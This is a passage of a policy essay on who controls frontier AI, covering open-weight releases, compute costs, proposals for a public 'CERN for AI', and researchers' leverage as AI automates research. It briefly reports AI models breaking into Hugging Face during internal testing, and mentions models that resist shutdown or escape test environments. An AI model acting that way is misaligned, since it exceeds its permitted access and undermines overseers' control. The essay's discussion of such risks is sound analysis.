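Without filtering, the extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth, which is a real but modest effect. Someone with enough compute could also train the published weights on hacking material again. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the filtered one, so an attacker could use that instead. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer determines what everyone can download.

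Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it also says that closed models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still better at hacking. Moonshot thinks open weights also help security, because they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Its rule should keep it from being the first to release a model with new dangerous abilities, but its open models can still become as dangerous as the leading closed ones a few months later. Keeping frontier models in few hands therefore delays the spread of dangerous abilities but doesn't stop it, unless the leaders also slow down.

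### What a small group can get wrong

Having fewer developers lowers the chance of a reckless release, but also the chance that someone will do something useful that the others wrongly reject. If each developer independently has a 30% chance of wrongly withholding a valuable tool, the chance that nobody releases it is 30% with one developer and about 0.2% with five.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule against acting alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that society has gained from people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Still, an AI company's employees could hardly expose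 its misconduct if they first needed most of their colleagues to agree.

The formula also leaves out what a company does with a model it keeps private. Anthropic secretly weakened Fable's answers to some researchers, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while still in internal testing. A company far ahead of everyone else could use its best model to gain commercial or political power, and few outsiders could notice or resist.

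Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and outsiders who find faults that insiders miss lower each developer's chance of making a harmful release. If that chance is 1% for each of twenty developers, the chance of at least one harmful release is 18%, compared with 23% for five developers at 5% each. Nobody knows whether outside scrutiny lowers the rate that much, but a fall from 5% to about 1.3% would be enough to make twenty developers as safe as five.

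But outsiders can do much of this work without public weights. AISI tested Mythos Preview while the public could not use it, and evaluators who can switch off a model's safeguards see more than any customer. A company can still refuse such access unless a law requires it, and testers who find a danger may have no power to stop the release. The case for few hands is therefore a strong argument against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, but a much weaker one against giving outsiders a legal right to inspect them.

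### Who has a mandate

Even if frontier AI is safer in few hands, someone has to decide who controls it. The companies' managers answer to boards, investors and the law, but the public did not elect them. Customers who pay for a service have not thereby agreed to the risks of the next model. Anthropic may well have chosen sensibly in April, but it also decided which organisations could protect themselves first, and those it left out had no say. This is why Bengio wanted a public agency to make such decisions.

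Researchers have no better claim to speak for the public than AI companies do. The 400 scientists who signed October's letter on cybersecurity chose themselves. Their expertise qualifies them to estimate how likely an accident is, but not to decide how much risk other people should accept in return for new medicines. Researchers also have their own interests, since academics want compute and many company employees own shares in their employers.

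Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote among everyone able to act as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but they recognize that it would leave out people who could have built the technology and declined because they thought it too dangerous. In AI, the vote would exclude the academics who turned down jobs at the companies, as well as the millions of people who have to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote.

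Researchers don't need public permission to turn down a job or to sign a petition, since a petition leaves the decision to the government. A consortium of scientists would need it to publish the weights of a frontier model, just as a company would, because publication exposes everyone to a risk that nobody can later remove. A legislature could give that permission by deciding which tests any model must pass before release, but it could not consent on behalf of people in other countries.

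## How much compute and money researchers could assemble

People usually quote the cost of a frontier model's final training run, which is only a small part of the total cost. A company also has to buy or rent chips, power them, pay researchers, obtain data and run many experiments. Researchers outside the companies who wanted to train such a model and publish its weights would face the same costs with far less money, though they could save some by learning from others.

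### What a frontier model costs

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training runs, using estimates by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the computing power and money behind AI. A decade ago, the most expensive run cost under $1 million. By July 2026, the record was hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, so it has doubled about once a year since 2023.

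Other estimates of the growth are higher. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the current factor at 3.5. Recent growth is hard to measure because outsiders know little about how much compute went into closed models after early 2025. The rate matters to anyone planning a public laboratory, because a run that costs $300 million today would cost $1.2 billion in two years if the cost doubled annually, but $3.7 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

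Experiments cost several times more than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These percentages are uncertain, and the final runs' share of the calculations was probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

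Epoch AI has also broken down the three companies' total spending. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year and do not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
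| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (counted with staff) | 27% | 15% |

Staff are therefore a large cost, even at companies that pay far less than Anthropic does. The table omits data costs because companies rarely report them separately. One clue to their size is the $1.5 billion settlement Anthropic agreed to in 2025 with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

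Most of what a company pays for compute goes on chips and the machines around them. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, or about $8.5 billion a year to own once the purchases are spread over their useful lives. Servers make up 60% of that annual cost. Electricity makes up about $590 million, or 7%, on the model's assumptions about prices and use, but a site still needs enough power to run its chips.

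The leading companies' spending on compute and infrastructure is growing very fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on them from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about $50 billion in 2026.

### What researchers have

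Counting everything in H100-equivalents makes it easier to compare a supercomputer with a grant or a company's data centres. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the standard for training AI models in 2023. A newer chip that does twice as many calculations per second counts as two H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. It forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will roughly quadruple their compute during 2026.

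Public machines are much smaller. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation. Alps, the Swiss machine on which the Apertus team trained its model, has nearly 11,000. Stanford's Marlowe cluster opened with 248, which is a lot for a university.

Money can be converted into compute using the price of renting a chip. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip closely related to the H100. At $2.50, running one chip all year costs about $22,000. The last three rows of this table are calculated as if all the money went on rent, so they overstate what researchers could run.

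| Resource | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,700,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | more than 1,000,000 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 11,000 |
| Marlowe (Stanford) | 250 |
| US national resource (NAIRR), at the $2.6 billion over six years proposed in 2023 | 20,000 |
| Konwinski's $100 million for Laude, spent in one year | 4,600 |
| The $152 million award to Ai2 (OMAI), spread over five years | 1,400 |

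The supercomputers JUPITER and Alps together have about 2% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and they also serve climate scientists, physicists and many others. A decade ago, a government supercomputer was often the largest machine a researcher could hope to use. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes a study which found that companies now own 80% of the AI machines it covered, up from 40% in 2019.

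The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was meant to give American academics a shared pool of compute and data. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed a $2.6 billion budget for it. The National Science Foundation started a NAIRR pilot a year later, relying partly on contributions from companies. Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits.

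Laude spreads its money over many projects rather than putting it into one large machine. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) describes Laude's purpose as funding computer science that might otherwise "die on the vine", beginning with a batch of grants it calls "slingshots". Spreading the money this way is sensible for testing ideas but will not produce a frontier model.

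Academics were short of compute well before the present boom. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that only about a tenth had access to H100s. AI companies have added so much compute since then that the survey is now useful mainly as history.

### Sharing the cost of experiments

Researchers who publish everything can get more research out of the same money. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort is exploratory. A closed company's rivals have to repeat much of its exploratory work. Ai2's new machines are meant to produce results that other laboratories can use without repeating the work.

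Suppose ten laboratories each plan to spend $10 million training a model, 82% of it on exploration. Working in secret, they would spend $100 million in total. If they needed exactly the same experiments and shared them all, they would pay $8.2 million once for exploration and $1.8 million each for the final runs. This would cut the total by nearly three quarters, to $26.2 million.

Real laboratories would save less because they have different goals and need to check whether a published method works on their own data. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they could learn from the companies ahead of them. It adds that large companies can also copy small ones, particularly those that publish. Sharing therefore lets a research commons do more with its budget without necessarily helping it catch up.

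### A laboratory with CERN's budget

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for a public institution that could do what no university can do alone. About two dozen countries fund its budget of about $1.5 billion a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending in the latest 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. An AI laboratory with CERN's budget would have about 0.2% of that amount.

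This comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. Most of the companies' equipment serves customers rather than making new models. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which ads and posts to show. Some of the money buys future capacity or maintains old systems, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

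Research spending is a fairer comparison, and on that measure a public laboratory looks far less hopeless:

| Spending | Amount | CERN's budget as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 3% |
| OpenAI's compute for research and training, 2024 | $5 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic's compute for research and training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 37% |
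| Final runs of the models OpenAI released, 2024 | about $0.5 billion | 300% |

The last three rows are out of date, though. If Anthropic's research compute grew fourfold in 2026, like its total compute spending, the laboratory's share would fall from 37% to about 9%. Another year of such growth would reduce that share to about 2%.

In other ways the 0.2% makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a year's spending leaves out what the companies already own or have reserved. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That equals almost 600 years of CERN's budget, though Anthropic has about two decades to spend it.

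Latecomers also pay more for compute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May. A public laboratory without a long-term contract would pay the higher price, and it might not find enough chips at any price. Even Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because its suppliers delivered capacity late.

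A gigawatt site also takes time to build, about two years. At $38 million a megawatt, a laboratory with CERN's annual budget of $1.5 billion could afford a site of only about 40 megawatts, with nothing left that year for staff or electricity. A site that small would be easier to connect to the grid, though.

### A CERN for AI

European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2018, when the research network CLAIRE adopted the idea. Some proposals are for a shared machine on which scientists from many countries would run their own projects, while others are for an institution that would train frontier models itself.

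CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, rules that would appeal to many supporters of open science. CERN also brings rival universities together, because none of them can build an accelerator alone. But its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, has been in use since 2008, and AI chips become obsolete much sooner than that. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. Governments that agreed to build a CERN for AI would have to agree again every few years to replace most of the facility.

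Judging by the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, a public laboratory with CERN's budget could have paid to run both companies and had money left over. At their 2025 rate of spending, MiniMax would have cost about $420 million a year and Z.ai about $620 million. Both companies have published most of their models, so this budget would have been enough to produce serious open-weight models some way behind the frontier.

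This example is an imperfect guide because costs have risen since 2025 and because Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude, using more than 13 million exchanges. MiniMax's model may therefore owe part of its ability to Anthropic's spending, and Anthropic's terms would forbid a public laboratory to use the same method.

Reaching the frontier would cost far more. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that an ambitious CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. That total is several times CERN's annual budget, but OpenAI alone expects to spend more on compute in 2026.

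In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It called the project, a partnership with companies, "akin to a CERN for AI". If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, each site would have the equivalent of roughly 230,000 H100s, nearly ten times the computing power of the JUPITER supercomputer. But companies would share the cost and the machines, so academics would get only part of that computing power.

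OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep quadrupling their compute every year forever. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling theirs while the world's total tripled each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as factories produced chips. A public laboratory might then fall behind more slowly, but it would be trying to buy chips when two companies already had most of them.

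### Training spread over many sites

Recht proposed that institutions share their idle machines. The main technical obstacle is communication between the machines. In ordinary large-scale training, many chips process different pieces of the data, and after each step they have to exchange the weight changes they computed. This is quick inside one building, where the cables are very fast, but slow between cities.

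Suppose two universities want to train a model with 10 billion weights over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. After each training step, they have to send each other about 20 gigabytes of changes to the weights, which takes 160 seconds. If the chips need 10 seconds to calculate each step, they will work for only 10 of every 170 seconds.

The universities can avoid most of the waiting by exchanging results less often. Each trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before they combine the results. The chips then work for 5,000 seconds between 160-second exchanges, so they are busy 97% of the time. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, and reported that in their tests it did as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The following year, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1,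 a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents.

A drawback of this method is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and a result for a small model may not hold for one hundreds of times larger. Each site must also hold a complete copy. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 45,000 gigabytes, or the memory of about 560 H100s. Alps and JUPITER have enough memory to take part, but Stanford's Marlowe cluster does not.

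Even if spreading training across sites worked perfectly, it would not add any compute. If the owners of the Alps and JUPITER supercomputers gave up every other use of their machines for a year, they would still have only 2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Spreading the training is most useful to institutions that already have large machines and want to train one open model together. For them it also solves a political problem, because each country can spend its money at home.

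### Smaller models

Small models are well within researchers' reach. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ calculations.

An H100's peak speed is almost 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but it usually runs at about a quarter of that in training. The training run would take about 135,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $340,000 at $2.50 an hour. Marlowe's 248 chips could finish it in a little over three weeks. If exploratory work uses 82% of the project's compute, the whole project would need about $1.9 million of compute, which a large research grant could cover.

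Small models are also getting better. Ai2 reports that its 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2, a model for images and video, beats the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key tests. Its Olmo Hybrid model has a new design that in some cases matches earlier models with half the training data.

Some questions, however, need a larger model. To study why a model resists shutdown or escapes a test environment, a scientist needs one that can do these things. A method that prevents such behaviour in a small model may also fail in a large one. Researchers can form a hypothesis cheaply, but they may need a company or a national laboratory to test it at full size.

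### Research that needs no frontier-scale training

Many scientists don't need to train a large model. They can write benchmarks, look for errors in published results, or study an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. Studying such a model still takes hardware. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in four bits, so a laboratory needs at least 18 H100s to hold it. Renting 24, to leave room for the work, would cost $60 an hour, or about $10,000 for a week. A university department could afford that for an important experiment, but not all year.

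Researchers can work with strong published models for a tiny fraction of what those models cost to train, but they depend on someone else's decision to publish. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, academics could go on studying Kimi K3, but their results would slowly become less relevant to the models people were using. They can also study closed models from the outside, but they need the companies' permission and either money or donated access.

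### Gifts from the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its best public models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme would start with 10,000 people that summer and grow through 2027. Applicants must work at selected research-intensive universities, and each can invite up to four colleagues, who count towards the total. OpenAI does not train its models on their data by default. The offer is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research, which also includes a $50 million fund for research institutions.

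OpenAI's offer of free AI to 100,000 scientists is extremely useful to many of them. A biologist who could not afford the best model can now use it to analyse genetic data or write code. The $250 million cost is half a percent of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026) connects the offer with OpenAI's success that same week in making its agents cheaper to run. OpenAI also says that researchers' feedback will help it improve its models.

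A biologist who gets free access to a closed model has less reason to campaign for an open alternative. If most scientists mainly want a good tool at a low price, a company can satisfy them for much less than a government would spend building a research commons.

Gifts also make it more expensive to oppose the companies. In the earlier example of 100 paid testers, refusing to work cost each tester $5,000 and made financial sense only if the tester had more than a 25% chance of making the difference. If each tester also has free access worth $3,000 a year and expects to lose it by refusing, the cost rises to $8,000 and the necessary chance to 40%. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, as long as the testers think it might withdraw the access.

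It is hard to tell how often researchers hold back for this reason, because people seldom say that they have censored themselves. OpenAI's announcement contains no request that participants avoid criticising it. The best-known case of alleged pressure involves New America, a Washington think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google and the family foundation of its then chairman, Eric Schmidt. In 2017 New America parted with a team that researched monopolies, soon after the team's leader, Barry Lynn, had praised a European fine against Google. Lynn blamed Google's influence. New America denied this and said that Lynn had been a difficult colleague. Whichever account is right, the episode could have made researchers at other institutions with the same donors more wary of criticising them.

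Ai2 depends instead on Nvidia, which supports the OMAI project with B300 systems and software, as Wells explains in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. Noah Smith, who leads the project, said that "we can't build the models without compute" and that this is why Nvidia matters so much to it. Once the machines are running, Ai2 can plan several years of work around them, whereas a company can end free access to a model at any time. Ai2 could criticise OpenAI without risking its hardware, but it would find it harder to campaign against Nvidia's power over the chip market, particularly when the machines needed replacing.

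Public money gives researchers only partial independence, because it mostly buys the same company's chips and governments can withdraw it too. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. A laboratory would be safer with several funders and several years' money in advance. If no funder paid more than a fifth of its costs, it could lose any one of them and still keep most of its staff.

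## How far the companies depend on researchers

Academics need the companies' compute, but the companies also need researchers and pay some of them very large sums. In 2025, Meta made offers that could exceed $100 million in the first year alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer of $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up.

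Such an offer shows how much a company thinks a researcher could add, but not that it couldn't do without them. Companies can also fill gaps by hiring from competitors, as Meta did when it recruited at least 16 scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. OpenAI still has some of the strongest models despite losing those ten.

The scarcest expertise is probably in running very large training projects. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and many problems appear only when thousands of chips work together. One of Meta's recruits, Jack Rae, had been a technical lead at Google for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Universities can hardly prepare people for such a job, because they cannot afford training runs of that size.

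Universities supply most of the people who later learn frontier work at the companies, since most new AI PhDs from American universities go to industry. Sanders and Schneier cite a statistical model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Because this compares two extremes, it doesn't show how many researchers leave overall. For example, if one in a thousand of those veterans left each year, one in ten of the highly cited younger researchers would. But the gap suggests that companies are taking many of the people who would otherwise have led university groups for the next thirty years.

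Researchers also care about more than money. Sanders and Schneier report that researchers accept salaries roughly 20% lower for industry jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. A company could therefore save on salaries by letting researchers publish, though a leading company would probably lose far more by revealing to its rivals how its models work.

### The replacement argument

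A researcher who thinks of refusing a job at an AI company will often hear that it would make no difference. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If this researcher refuses, the company will give the job to someone else.
2. That person will do the same work, just as well and just as soon.
3. The refusal will therefore change nothing about what the company produces.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is often false. A company that pays $100 million for one person presumably does not think the next candidate is just as good. Even an equally good replacement needs time to learn the company's code and machines, and a two-month delay matters in a race. If the replacement comes from a rival, the rival has the vacancy. That does little for someone who wants to slow the whole industry, but it helps someone who objects to one company.

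If researchers who leave over safety concerns are replaced by people who care less about safety, the company may become more reckless. This is a serious argument for staying, and it is strongest for those who look for dangers rather than make models more capable.

The argument also fails when many people withdraw at once. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and could find 40 equally good ones within three months. If 40 or fewer leave, the company loses almost nothing. If 200 leave, 160 posts, about a third of the total, stay empty or go to weaker candidates, even though each of the 200 could truthfully say that leaving alone would have changed nothing. If researchers at rival companies also refused, the company might not find even 40 replacements, because many of its best candidates work for those rivals.

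Google lost several prominent researchers in the summer of 2026. On 5 August it announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several others were leaving to found Discovery Loop, a start-up aiming to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research. Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind at the same time, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Two days later, Albergotti wrote in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* (2026) that Google was six months behind the best models at coding and might never regain the lead. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

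The loss of a few famous people did not stop Google. It may still have done damage, since work on those models had probably begun before August and the effects may only appear in later ones. Google was also in trouble before the announcement. Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at DeepMind, so the delays may have partly caused the departures.

### A formula for leverage

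A group's leverage depends on how much of the work it does and how much of that work the company can replace in time. As a share of the company's research output, it is

leverage = share of output withdrawn × fraction that cannot be replaced in the relevant period

Suppose that strikers do 30% of a company's research. On the first day, before the company has replaced anyone, its research output falls by 30%. If the company has replaced half of the strikers' work after a month, output is 15% below normal, and if it has replaced nine-tenths after six months, output is only 3% below normal. Strikers therefore have the most leverage in the first weeks, especially if the company is about to release a model. If the company's research is worth $200 million a month, a 15% fall costs it $30 million a month.

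This formula treats output as if it depended only on people, but AI research also needs compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has proposed a simple model that includes both, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, progress means the rate at which a company improves its methods. If compute stays the same, the model gives these results:

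| Research labour lost, after replacement | Fall in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 15% | 9% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 72% |

The 15% loss of labour in the example would thus slow progress by only about 9%, because the remaining researchers would each have more chips to work with. But each further withdrawal does more damage than the last, and raising the share of labour withdrawn from 60% to 90% slows progress by almost twice as much as withdrawing the first 30%. The exponents are rough guesses, and in the model all researchers are interchangeable. If the strikers included the only people who could repair a failing training run, the company could lose much more progress.

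A company can also move chips from one project to another. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A strike by a single team might have a similar result. It would delay that team's model, which could be what the strikers wanted, but most of the company's chips would stay in use.

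### How much research AI already does

AI systems could make it much easier for a company to replace strikers. All three leading companies have published figures on how much of their work AI does, but each measured something different.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated how automated each task was. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The rise since February is striking, even if the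 exact figure is doubtful because Anthropic used its own model to judge Claude's contribution.

According to OpenAI, agents across its whole research organisation did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program and testing it. The figure adds up the agents' running time, and one researcher can run several at once. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this does not mean that researchers got 3.1 times as much done. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea counts as a full day. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

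Google DeepMind's figure suggests the least automation. In October, the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It also reported no significant acceleration in its progress. In November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though a company can get real help from AI and still need people for most code changes.

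### Writing code and deciding what to write

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers still choose what Claude should build, notice when it has misunderstood, and decide whether to trust the result. If they all left, Claude could write as much code as before, but nobody would do this work, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose 80% of its engineers.

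Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has estimated how far extra code increases a researcher's output. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the simplest model that Kwa (2026) considers, a researcher's output rises by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises about 2.8 times, not eight. AI may also use more lines than a person to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and output only doubles. Progress rises even less, because it also depends on compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes progress about 1.8 times faster.

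People also have to check the extra code. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* describes a study in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of finished software. Requests for review nearly doubled, and reviews took 49% longer. Frontier companies may do better because they are automating review too. When Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on its Claude website.

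### Does automation weaken researchers or concentrate their leverage?

If AI does more of the research, researchers may lose their leverage, because a company can keep working without them. But if a small number of people direct all the AI agents, a company may depend on each of them more than it ever depended on an ordinary researcher.

Both predictions fit the formula. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 researchers, who do 3% of the work, go on strike. If the company can replace only half of that work in time, it loses 1.5% of its output. Now suppose automation lets 100 people do what the 1,000 did. Thirty strikers would then direct 30% of the work, and if the company could still replace only half of it, the loss would be 15%. But if the other 70 people could easily take over the strikers' agents, so that only a twentieth of the strikers' work was irreplaceable, the loss would again be 1.5%.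 The effect of automation therefore depends on whether the agents are just as useful under someone else's direction.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives the largest estimate of how much the agents add. She starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since researchers' labour is only one input to progress, Cotra reckons that AI must be multiplying that labour by something like ten.

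The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to match its faster researchers, which would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. In April, Greenblatt put the speed-up in labour at about 1.55 times in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Kwa's central estimate in July was that coding agents multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.5. Some of this disagreement may reflect real improvement between April and November.

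There is good evidence that leverage is moving towards people with expertise and judgment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so an expert's agents would probably achieve less if a novice directed them. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and it expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

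But AI is also getting better at judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For its best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, but this cannot explain the improvement.

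In another experiment, Anthropic gave two human researchers and a team of Claude agents the same AI safety problem, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

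At the end of 2026, automation is probably affecting researchers' leverage in different ways. Those who mostly carry out other people's ideas are losing leverage. OpenAI staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting, and attendance has fallen at the help sessions several teams there held for researchers. One team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Researchers who decide what to try, and who can tell a real result from a mistake, are probably gaining leverage for now. A union of all AI researchers would therefore be weaker than its size suggests. A few dozen senior people could be stronger, but they are also the people a company can most easily afford to keep happy.

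Even senior researchers could lose most of their leverage within a few years if the companies succeed in automating research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as a business plan built around automating its own research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

Some observations would help to tell which prediction is right:

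| Observation | If leverage is disappearing | If it is concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| A senior team leaves | Delays get shorter with each new generation of AI | Delays stay long or get longer |
| A less experienced person takes over an expert's agents | The results are almost as good | The results are much worse |
| Researchers' pay | Falls even for the most sought-after | Rises for a few while others lose ground |
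| Planning and choice of problems | Agents do a growing share | People still do nearly all of it |

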